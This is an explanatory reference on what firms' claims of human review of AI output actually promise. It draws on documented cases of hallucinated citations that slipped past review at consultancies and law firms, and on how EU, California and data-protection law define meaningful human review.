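# What a human-in-the-loop claim in a professional service guarantees

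## What firms say about human review, and four things it can mean

A human-in-the-loop claim is a firm's statement that a person reviews the output of an AI system before the firm uses or delivers it. Consultancies, law firms, accountants and hospitals now include such statements on their websites and in client contracts. Their staff use generative AI, software that writes text in response to instructions, for work that clients pay for as expert work. The software makes mistakes, and the statement is meant to reassure clients that a qualified person catches them. How much clients should rely on it depends on exactly what the firm has promised, which is less clear than it seems.

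Professional organisations now commonly use generative AI. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that 40% of more than 1,500 respondents in law, tax, accounting, corporate risk and government said their organisations use it, up from 22% a year earlier. Individual use looks higher. Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) reports that 74% of the 1,816 professionals in another survey, conducted in March and April 2026, said they use AI tools several times a week.

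### Where AI enters the work, and where a person checks it

Consultants tend to use AI early, to gather material and analyse data, and again when drafting. The Management Consultancies Association, a British trade body, surveyed its members at the start of 2026. According to the business magazine Raconteur, 76% of the firms use AI for research, about 69% for data analysis and around two thirds for writing. Solon and McBurney, reporting interviews by King's College London with senior people at 11 professional firms, describe a "20-60-20 rule" in which people do the first fifth of a task, framing the problem, and the last fifth, judging the result, while AI does the middle. This rule of thumb comes from a few interviews and nobody has measured it, but it puts the human check late in the task, close to the deadline.

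In litigation, a lawyer asks a research tool for precedents, has it draft an argument, checks the draft and files it with the court. The Thomson Reuters Institute found that among legal professionals who already use generative AI, 80% use it for legal research, 74% for document review and 59% for drafting briefs or memos. The essential check is for someone to open each cited case and confirm that it exists and supports the point.

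Audit firms, which examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on them, have gone further and handed whole steps of their work to agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through several actions without being told each one. EY (2026) announced in April that it was building agents into the platform that its 130,000 audit staff use on 160,000 audits. Alkan reports in *Audit's not-so-secret agents* that EY's agents can already help assign tasks, raise review notes and start requests to clients, and that evidence-gathering agents were due later in 2026. Auditors check the agents' output. KPMG's head of AI for audit told Alkan that the job is moving "from execution to steering, review and critical assessment".

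Medicine uses AI mostly for paperwork. An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a clinical note and letters. The clinician is supposed to correct these drafts before they enter the record. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of physicians said they use at least one AI application in their practice. (The survey's headline figure of 81% counts awareness as well as use.) About 28% use AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes one rollout in the NHS, the British public health service, that will give scribes to 10,000 clinicians in its first year. Review works differently in diagnosis, because the physician weighs the AI's suggestion while forming a judgement and may never have a finished document to review.

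### The errors that the review is for

The best-known fault is hallucination, where fluent AI output states something false or cites something that does not exist. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, treats it as one of five faults. The other four are omissions, distortions of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Anyone can expose an invented court case by looking it up, but an omission leaves nothing to look up, so only a reviewer who knows the source material will notice it.

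The most visible count is a public list, kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, of court decisions in which a party relied on hallucinated content. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at about 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026). The list includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it gives no error rate, and some of the growth may come from judges looking harder. Specialist research tools that fetch real documents before answering also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33%, though that figure is old for this field. Consultancies have had similar problems. Deloitte, for example, gave a partial refund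 for a report on Australia's welfare system that contained invented citations.

### How firms word the claim

The English law firm Hodge Jones & Allen tells clients in *Use Of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools* that "all outputs are reviewed by a human". It later narrows this to outputs "used or relied on in connection with your matter", which is sensible because unused drafts don't need review. Neither version says that the reviewer will be a lawyer. The patent attorneys Barker Brettell are more exact: "An attorney reviews and verifies any AI‑assisted output before it is used." Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and your health care* tells patients that everything the AI scribe produces is "reviewed, checked and approved by your clinician". The consultancy Cornerstone Research promises AI output "the same rigorous human review and scrutiny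 that we apply to all our work", which is informative only if the client knows what the ordinary review involves.

Other firms use softer wording. ICF's *Our AI guiding principles* says that with human-in-the-loop practices "we aim to ensure" accurate output. KPMG markets its audit platform as "AI‑enabled. Human‑led." The model clauses in Texas Bar Practice's *Sample AI Disclosures for Attorney Client Contracts* (2025) commit a law firm to using AI tools "only under attorney supervision". A lawyer can supervise the use of a tool by choosing it and training the staff, without ever reading its output.

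Organisations occasionally admit that no human review took place. The web version of the FRC's guidance on human review is an AI conversion of a PDF, and the FRC warns at the top that "No human verification has been conducted of the converted content." This warning is clearer than most claims that a human did review something.

### Approving each item, or watching the system

Under the strict arrangement, a person must approve each item before it leaves the firm. Under the looser one, called "human-on-the-loop", the system runs and people review only the anomalies and exceptions it sends them. *Mind the Gap* (McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues, 2026), an article for professional firms and their insurers, notes that some industries are already looking to move to the looser arrangement as volumes grow.

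The phrase "human in the loop" does not reliably distinguish reviewing the final output from overseeing the steps before it. The FRC's definition covers anyone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime", so a person who sets the goal and authorises one step halfway through would qualify without reading the result. The FRC reserves "review" for the final output and uses "oversight" for what people do at control points along the way, such as looking at intermediate results or permitting the system to continue. KPMG (2025) announced agents for its audit platform "while maintaining a human-in-the-loop". Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported that the firm would pilot agents that oversee other AI tools and start the next steps themselves. The two announcements are compatible, but a client who knows only the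 slogan cannot tell how many pieces of work a person looks at.

Sign-off is a recorded approval, consisting of a name, a date and perhaps a ticked box. It shows that someone approved an item, but not that they examined it. LexisNexis' *Can your firm explain how it uses AI?*, which advises law firms, treats the lawyer's review and the final sign-off as separate entries in the record. This separation is right because the quality of the review behind a sign-off varies so much. McNerlin and colleagues describe a range from rigorous, documented review to "a cursory sign-off by someone without sufficient expertise or capacity".

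### What an ordinary sentence leaves open

A typical claim is that "all AI-assisted work is reviewed by a qualified professional", which doesn't specify who the reviewer is. Shu Firm's *AI Policy*, from an American law firm, specifies "an experienced attorney or senior paralegal", though the two have different training. The FRC asks for more than a general qualification. It expects the reviewer to be competent to identify likely faults in the kind of output under review, which for some tools means a specialist. A tax partner, for example, is a qualified professional but may not be able to help with a pension model.

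The client also cannot tell what the reviewer sees. The reviewer may have only the finished draft, or may also have the instructions, the source documents and marks showing which passages AI wrote. What the reviewer has determines what kind of check is possible. For an AI summary, the FRC suggests that the reviewer may need to read the original material. For an AI-generated list of risks in a company's accounts, the auditor may need to work out the risks independently and compare. Reading the draft only for sense is a much lighter check. It is also more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and give too little weight to contrary evidence.

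None of the firms quoted above says how long a review takes. Among the official texts, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* comes closest. It requires clinicians to check the notes after every use, within a period "that allows for a meaningful review", but this governs when the check happens more than how long it lasts.

The reviewer's power to reject work is easy to overlook. NHS England requires clinicians to correct inaccuracies before the information enters the record, which gives the review some force. In a consultancy, the reviewer may find a problem the evening before the client's board meeting, and whether they can hold the report back depends on the firm's habits and on who outranks whom.

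The last word to examine is "all". The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in the state, offers a sample policy for an imaginary firm under which users must meticulously review all AI output. The next clause lets the managing partner grant exceptions for mass data processing, where reading everything would defeat the purpose of the tool, and requires the client's informed written consent where the firm cannot take full responsibility for the result. The exception is reasonable, but a firm that adopted it and wrote "all" on its website would be telling clients something its own policy contradicts. The term "AI-assisted" is also a problem, because the firm has to know which work involved AI. LexisNexis' *AI Is Accelerating Consulting and Introducing Risk*, a vendor's page, cites an industry report in which 54% of consultants admitted using AI tools without approval. Such work can go through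 the firm's ordinary checks without anyone knowing to look for an AI's mistakes.

### The four promises

A human-in-the-loop claim can carry any of four promises, which this reference will call by the names in the list:

1. Procedure: the firm has a review process for AI output.
2. Act: a person reviewed this item.
3. Effect: the review lowers errors to a stated level.
4. Answerability: a named party answers for the errors that remain.

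An invented case shows how a claim of human review can be true in one sense and false in another. A consultancy writes a report on nurse staffing for a group of hospitals, and AI drafts most of it. The draft contains 200 statements that someone could check against a source, and ten of them are false.

The firm has a written policy that a senior consultant reviews every such report. The consultant is on leave the week this one is due, and the project manager sends it out unread, so the firm has broken the act promise even though it kept the procedure promise.

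Now suppose she is at her desk and spends an hour and a half on the report. She improves the summary and corrects two false statements that strike her as odd, but she opens none of the sources. Her review leaves eight false statements, or four in every hundred statements. If the firm had promised at most one in a hundred, the report would have far exceeded that rate.

If the reviewer has two days and the sources, she finds eight of the ten errors. The two that remain make an error rate of exactly one in a hundred, so the firm keeps the effect promise. But one of them is in the nurse-to-bed ratio that the hospitals use to plan their hiring. The contract names nobody to answer for errors and excludes the firm's liability for them, so the hospitals bear the cost.

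The later meanings don't depend on the earlier ones, though. A firm could promise to correct and pay for any error without reviewing anything, much as a shop takes back faulty goods it hasn't inspected. Some clients might prefer that to a careful review with no remedy.

Some evidence suggests a wide gap between promising a review procedure and following it. In the *Consulting Barometer* (2026) from emlyon, a French business school, 83% of 109 consultants said their firm has a written AI policy, but only 18% said their own team has shared and enforced standards for checking AI-assisted work. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and a team without common standards may still check its work, so the figures cannot show how many reports go out unread. They do suggest that a firm's AI policy is weak evidence that any particular report was checked.

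A client probably takes the ordinary sentence to mean that a competent person went through this document (the act) and that what is left in it is sound (the effect). This is an inference from what people think they are paying for, but sellers of legal software encourage that reading. Clio's *How to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Skeptical Legal Clients* advises lawyers to explain that the attorney "still reads everything". Taken literally, the ordinary sentence supports the act promise, since "all" covers each item and one unread report would make it false. It does not support the effect promise, because "reviewed" describes an activity and no result. Barker Brettell's "verifies" goes further, since to verify a statement is to establish that it is true, but the firm gives no error level. A firm has to promise answerability separately, as Barker Brettell does when it says that a qualified attorney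 "remains responsible for your work at all times". "Human-led" and "we aim to ensure" support the procedure promise at most. A client who has only the delivered report cannot tell whether the firm read it or merely has a policy of reading such reports.

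## Review policies that existed and reviews that failed

Clients seldom find out how a firm reviewed a particular document. The public learns about these reviews mostly from failures, when a court or a government client demanded an explanation and the firm's answer came out. Several of these firms had a written policy for checking AI output when the errors got through. Their explanations do not always make clear whether nobody reviewed the document, which breaks the act promise, or somebody reviewed it and missed the errors.

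### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the rules and software it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later the Australian Financial Review newspaper asked about cited sources that did not seem to exist. An academic, Christopher Rudge, had spotted them, according to Fortune (2025).

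Deloitte described its review in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which later released the letter under freedom-of-information law. The client had agreed to one AI tool, for analysing computer code. Just before issuing the report, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house system, to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations in a set style, which the firm called "publishing related tasks". Deloitte had trained everyone on the team in the "importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials". It told the department that the AI output had been "subject to review", and that the review had corrected some errors and missed others.

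Deloitte's review missed obvious errors. Six footnotes cited a nonexistent book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The report also quoted a judge, whose name it misspelt, from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. A reviewer who looks for a source that doesn't exist will notice, so an invented source that survives review is strong evidence that nobody looked for it. The reviewer may still have read the whole report for argument and style, and Deloitte could truthfully call that a review.

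The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had evidently clicked through the footnotes too. Emails it released include a list of twelve "formatting issues" that an official sent to Deloitte three days before delivery, nine of them about broken links. The citations to Crawford's supposed book had no links, so this check would not have caught them.

Deloitte's first re-check also failed. On the evening of the newspaper's enquiry, the firm told the department that it had reviewed the report again and that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation attributed to the judge, which was in the main text. The re-check seems to have concentrated on the four works the journalist had named. Deloitte replaced the missing book with one real chapter that Crawford had co-written, and cited it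 in all six footnotes, although the originals had pointed to six different page ranges. Deloitte made this substitution within a day, which suggests that the passages had never depended on the source they cited.

A thorough check was possible. The department's files contain a table in which a checker went through the references one by one and marked more than 40 entries in the final report as needing review. Many of the faults are trivial, such as a wrong year, but the checker labelled others "unable to locate" or "does not exist". Most of this work required patience and a search engine more than knowledge of welfare law.

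In October, Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia, apologised to the department in a letter (Deloitte (2025)) and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The September letter had described a review carried out in line with training and policy. Both could be true if, for example, a member of the team looked over the AI output but a more senior check never took place. The two explanations call for different remedies, and a client who had both letters still could not tell which was needed. Deloitte needs a better procedure if people followed the existing one and it failed, but if they ignored it, the procedure may be sound and the firm needs a way to make people follow it.

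The department asked for the last instalment back, A$97,587.11. It gave two reasons: the quality of the report, and Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte paid. CFO Dive puts the original contract at about A$440,000, so the refund came to a little over a fifth of the price. The firm stood by its findings after a further review under its Chief Risk Officer, and issued a corrected version on 26 September. Its covering letter mentioned a new disclosure about the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved all along. The letter did not mention the tools that had completed the citations. (The affair also led to new contract clauses, which belong to the section on contract terms.)

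### A health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

Two months after the corrected version appeared, Deloitte Canada faced similar questions. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid the firm C$1.6 million for a ten-year hiring plan for its health service. The government published the 526-page plan in May 2025. In November, a local news outlet found that it contained at least four citations to research that does not exist, according to The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*.

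These citations supported substantive points. Fortune (2025) reports that the plan used made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One invented article, quoted by CTV News, supposedly examined whether recruiting health workers locally instead of abroad is cost-effective, which is close to the question the province was paying to have answered.

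The province asked Deloitte to review the whole document. The firm replied that it stood by its recommendations and was "fully responsible for the quality of our work", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. This is a promise to answer for the work, but it leaves open whether anyone checked these citations before delivery.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

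The clearest example of two safeguards failing in different ways comes from Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* notes that the motion sought relief *ex parte*, meaning the court could act without first hearing the other side. A judge deciding such a motion depends heavily on the accuracy of what the lawyers file.

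The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the errors, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. The motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring group, wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologise. He attached a schedule of corrections, which listed dozens across several documents, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Many corrected page references or descriptions of rulings. Others removed or replaced authorities that an AI tool had apparently made up.

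Dietderich said that the firm had an AI policy and that the people preparing the motion had not followed it. The firm also had a separate procedure for checking citations, whether a person or AI had written them. In a passage quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, he conceded that this review had missed the AI's inaccurate citations and other errors that people seem to have made.

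The firm had an AI policy, but nobody applied it to this motion, which is a failure of the act. The firm says the citation review did take place, but it did not work, which is a failure of the effect. The reviewers missed ordinary human mistakes as well as the AI's, which suggests that the check was weak in general rather than that AI errors are unusually hard to spot. The urgency of the motion may be the reason. The firm probably knew the risk, since it advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI (Above the Law, 2026).

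The firm then re-reviewed every filing in the matter and told the court that it had found no other AI-related errors, only some clerical ones. Courts can punish lawyers for filings like this, as the section on who answers for errors discusses. How quickly the errors surfaced matters more for the act promise. Dietderich's apology reached the judge nine days after the motion. An opposing lawyer gains by checking every citation in a brief, while nobody had a comparable motive to check the Newfoundland plan.

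### Reports written to win business

The Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell documents were client work. Most of the other well-known cases involve free reports that consultancies publish to attract clients, which they call "thought leadership". GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and invented citations, built an automated system to search large consulting firms' public reports for faulty references. It publishes the results one report at a time.

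GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (May 2026) examined a 44-page report by EY Canada on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. GPTZero judged 16 of the report's 27 references to be hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). EY had named two partners and a senior manager as the report's authors. The report also contained a contradiction that an attentive reader could have caught without checking any sources. The summary valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and stated that 30% to 50% of them go unused. Page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion.

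GPTZero traced one of EY's false references, a non-existent McKinsey report, to a post on a small financial technology site that had cited it six months earlier. EY's writers or their software may therefore have copied the citation rather than invented it. EY withdrew its report. Information Age quoted the firm as saying that it has an "organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI", which is at most a promise about procedure.

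KPMG International came under similar scrutiny in June over its October 2025 report on customer experience and AI agents. GPTZero found that five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to a real source, 28 gave altered details of one, most often a wrong title, and 12 were too vague to trace. The altered citations are debatable, because a determined reader may still find the right page from a paraphrased title. GPTZero, which has a commercial interest in finding such errors, classed only 16 of the 28 as hallucinations.

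In its second check, GPTZero looked at whether the sources supported what KPMG had written. The results below cover the 33 citations it could match to a source.

| What the citation looked like | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

An accurate citation did not guarantee that the source supported the claim, though five is a small sample. One accurate citation led to a real article about the bank UBS that did not describe the AI agents KPMG had written about. Some garbled citations led to pages that did support the claim. A reviewer who only confirmed that each source exists would have approved the UBS passage and perhaps cut some true ones. Elsewhere, the report cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway as evidence that the company uses AI agents, but the release does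 not mention AI.

The Financial Times also verified the errors GPTZero reported, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had said about them. KPMG took the report down. A spokesperson, quoted by Going Concern, said that the firm expects its people to follow its guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". Those checks would have caught the errors, but the spokesperson did not say that anyone had carried them out on this report. GPTZero suspects that nobody did, which is plausible but is an inference.

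Similar cases followed. In July GPTZero examined four reports by PwC Middle East and found four invented citations. More seriously, one report claimed that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, but GPTZero found no evidence for this in the cited sources. Another report's references included a web address with a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. PwC told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder.

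In November GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. According to Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026), Accenture blamed human error for the mistakes in one paper, said it had found no evidence that AI caused them, and pointed out that the other two were not official Accenture publications. If Accenture is right, false citations written by people passed whatever check it applies before publishing, but the case doesn't show how well it reviews AI output.

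Marketing reports are weaker evidence than client work of whether firms keep their promises to clients. Nobody pays for them, so no client can ask for a refund, and a promise to review AI output "in connection with your matter" doesn't cover them. A firm may also take less care with a brochure than with advice it could be sued for. But these reports go out under the firm's name, and EY and PwC meant theirs to bring in work. International Accounting Bulletin notes that EY's consultants had used the loyalty report to promote their cybersecurity services. The failures are reason to doubt that a firm-wide AI policy is applied to everything the firm produces, but they don't show how carefully the same firm checks a tax opinion.

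### What known failures can prove

Outsiders exposed the errors in all these cases: an academic, a local newsroom, opposing lawyers and a software company. This largely reflects how cases become known. When a firm's own reviewer finds an invented source, she deletes it and the public doesn't hear about it. A list of scandals would therefore contain only failures even if review nearly always worked.

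The number of scandals is therefore a poor guide to the rate of failure. Suppose that large firms deliver 10,000 AI-assisted reports in a year and that ten are publicly found to contain invented sources. If outsiders notice half of the reports with invented sources, there were 20, or 0.2% of the total. If they notice only one in a hundred, there were 1,000, or 10%. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth. Gaetano (2026), in *False info, real problems*, calls hallucinations untamed even at the largest accounting firms, which is a fair description of what keeps happening but doesn't establish how often it happens.

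The chance of being noticed also varies widely between kinds of work. GPTZero can scan only what firms put online. Both Deloitte reports came to light after governments published them, and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion went to an opponent with strong reason to attack it. A confidential memo to a company's board has no such readers. The known cases also lean towards errors that an outsider can prove by looking something up, such as an invented book, and away from omissions or bad assumptions in a financial model. For both reasons, the true number of failures must be higher than the known number, but no one knows by how much.

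Academic publishing allows a better count because papers are public, so researchers can search all of them and not only those that somebody complained about. Raconteur cites a study in The Lancet that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, about 12 times the 2023 rate. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted after peer review. But these rates can't be applied to consulting or law, where the authors, deadlines and reviewers differ.

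These cases show that a firm can have a written review policy, trained staff and senior names on the cover, and still issue a document whose sources nobody opened. Even one such document means a client cannot infer from a firm's review procedure that someone followed it. The cases don't show that firms usually skip the review, or that human review is useless when someone does it properly.

In a letter of 27 October 2025, Australia's Department of Finance asked Deloitte how the firm had assured itself that similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere" (quoted in a press report reposted by the blog amediadragon, 2025). The department also wrote to the other agencies that had hired Deloitte in the past year. That was a sensible start, but those agencies had presumably accepted their reports without noticing anything wrong. Deloitte's published re-check covered the report already known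 to have problems and its companion statement, and Sullivan & Cromwell's covered the filings in one case. To answer the department's question, a firm would have to check the sources in a random sample of its delivered work, including reports that nobody has complained about.

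## What the law counts as human review

Deloitte described the AI output in its Australian welfare report as "subject to review", a phrase vague enough to include a check that missed a reference to a nonexistent book. Some laws must be more exact because they impose duties that depend on whether a person reviewed the AI's output. In the European Union, a publisher must label certain AI-written texts unless somebody reviewed them. In California, a clinic must put a disclaimer on an AI-written message about a patient's health unless a licensed provider read it. European data protection law gives people rights against decisions that a computer makes alone, but most of those rights no longer apply if a person takes a real part in the decision.

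The following case shows how these definitions differ. A qualified person opens an AI-drafted document, scrolls through it for twenty seconds and approves it. She has the training and authority to reject it, and the system logs her name and the time. Her firm would probably count this as a review, although at an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, she could have read only about 80 words.

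### Public-interest text in the European Union

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that AI did so. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

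The Act does not define "human review". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) describe it as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control, the alternative to human review, means that an editor or similar body has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

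The exclusions are stricter than anything in the firms' own statements. Spell-checking does not count as human review, nor does review by another AI system or "the mere existence of an editorial policy". Cursory approval without engaging with the substance does not count either. This rules out the twenty-second case, since nobody can check the facts of a document of any real length in that time. In one of its own examples, the Commission accepts AI-generated public safety warnings "approved by a public official" before release but does not mention what the official checked, which fits awkwardly with the exclusion of cursory approval.

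The exception also no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A publisher that made late AI edits like Deloitte's to an approved text covered by Article 50(4) would presumably need to review the text again or label it.

The exception also requires an identifiable party to hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers must be able to find that party's name and contact details easily. Of the four promises, Article 50(4) therefore requires the act of review and a form of answerability, but it sets no limit on the errors that may remain.

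Most professional work falls outside these rules. The Commission's list of texts that need no label includes a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on complying with regulations, because the consultant does not publish it. Internal reports and professional correspondence need no label for the same reason. The rules do cover investor reports on a listed company's website. It is less clear whether they would cover the free reports that EY and KPMG withdrew. Advertising is generally exempt, but a report that presents facts about fraud or public services to anyone who downloads it looks more like information for the public. A consultancy publishing such a report in the EU today would be unwise to rely on the advertising exemption.

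### What the Code of Practice lets a publisher leave unrecorded

A publisher can show that it complies by signing the European Commission's *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. By 9 September, 152 organisations had signed the part for users of AI, according to *The EU AI Act transparency Code of Practice* (2026) by the translation-software vendor Locize.

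Media companies that already work under editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Every other signatory that wants the exception needs a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and outlines the staff and organisational measures that ensure adequate review. Under the Code, this "does not entail having to document individual instances of human review", though signatories may record more about a review if they wish.

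The guidelines define review as something a person does to a particular text and rule out a policy as a substitute, but the Code calls for signatories to provide a policy as proof. An inspector looking into an approval that took twenty seconds might find the policy, the editor's contact details and the staffing plan in order, but no document about the approval itself.

The Code states that signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, but the European Commission says supervisors will focus on whether signatories have put the Code's measures in place. Publishers that haven't signed must explain how their own measures meet the law, and may receive more requests for information. Penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain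 to the authorities.

Locize advises publishers to keep a record of the review for each text. It has a commercial interest in this advice, since it sells software that produces such records. The advice is still sound, because a publisher without records could find it hard to prove that a particular text qualified for the exception.

### Messages to patients in California

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. These messages must say that AI generated them and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts appointment reminders, bills and any message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider".

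The reviewer needs a licence or certificate under the state's rules for health professions, but need not know the patient or specialise in the condition. The law does not define "read" or "reviewed", so what reviewing involves is vague.

Someone who scrolls through a two-page explanation of a biopsy result in twenty seconds has not "read" it, so the disclaimer should stay. But many messages to patients are shorter than 80 words, and twenty seconds is enough to read one of those. It is less certain that the provider has also "reviewed" it. "Reviewed" presumably requires something more than "read", since the legislature used both words, but the statute does not require the provider to compare the message with the patient's record. A nurse could read a fluent message saying that a potassium level is normal, approve it without opening the laboratory result, and have a fair argument that the exemption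 applies. The EU guidelines would reject the same review because they require at least some fact-checking.

AB 3030 requires no record of the review, and the patient can't tell from the message what happened. If the message has no disclaimer, a person may have written it, a provider may have approved an AI draft, or the clinic may have broken the law. The state can act against clinics through their licences, and its medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians, but a patient who doesn't know AI was involved has little reason to complain.

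### Decisions about people, and the Uber drivers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as when software rejects a job applicant. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, as Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* explains.

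Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right would offer little protection if adding any employee to the process were enough to escape it, so the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) summarises their test as requiring involvement that is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

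Uber's dispute with four drivers, whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud, shows how hard that test can be to pass. According to *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols told them to look at facts beyond the software's warning. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that both had to agree before Uber closed an account, and that the district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention". On paper, this procedure was stronger than those most consultancies describe for their AI output.

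The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had made the decisions about three of the drivers by automated means alone. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also had no examples or figures showing that the risk team in Kraków had spoken to blocked drivers before making a final decision. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The quotation comes from Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

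The fourth driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The court found that Uber had failed to show what the Kraków team did in the other three cases, not that the team had never looked at them. The protocols and the two-person rule showed that Uber had a procedure, but the court wanted evidence of the reviews themselves. An interview is imperfect evidence, because an employee can hold one after already making the decision, but it leaves a trace that a click doesn't. A firm defending the twenty-second approval with only a name and a time in a log would be in much the same position as Uber, and in a worse one if the log also showed that the approval took twenty seconds.

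In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, says the Dutch regulator found no human intervention when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or when it blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions* says the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022. It also gives Uber's reply that it never automated permanent account closures and never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine is a weaker precedent on nominal review than the 2023 judgment because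 the regulator found that there had been no review.

The regulator also addressed the quality of review in a March 2025 draft, described in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. It argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case warrants. The second requirement is more demanding, because a reviewer who has that authority on paper but never uses it might still fail.

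Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act does not specify how long or how closely a person must review a decision, so whether the twenty-second approval counts would depend on the facts, though it would probably fail.

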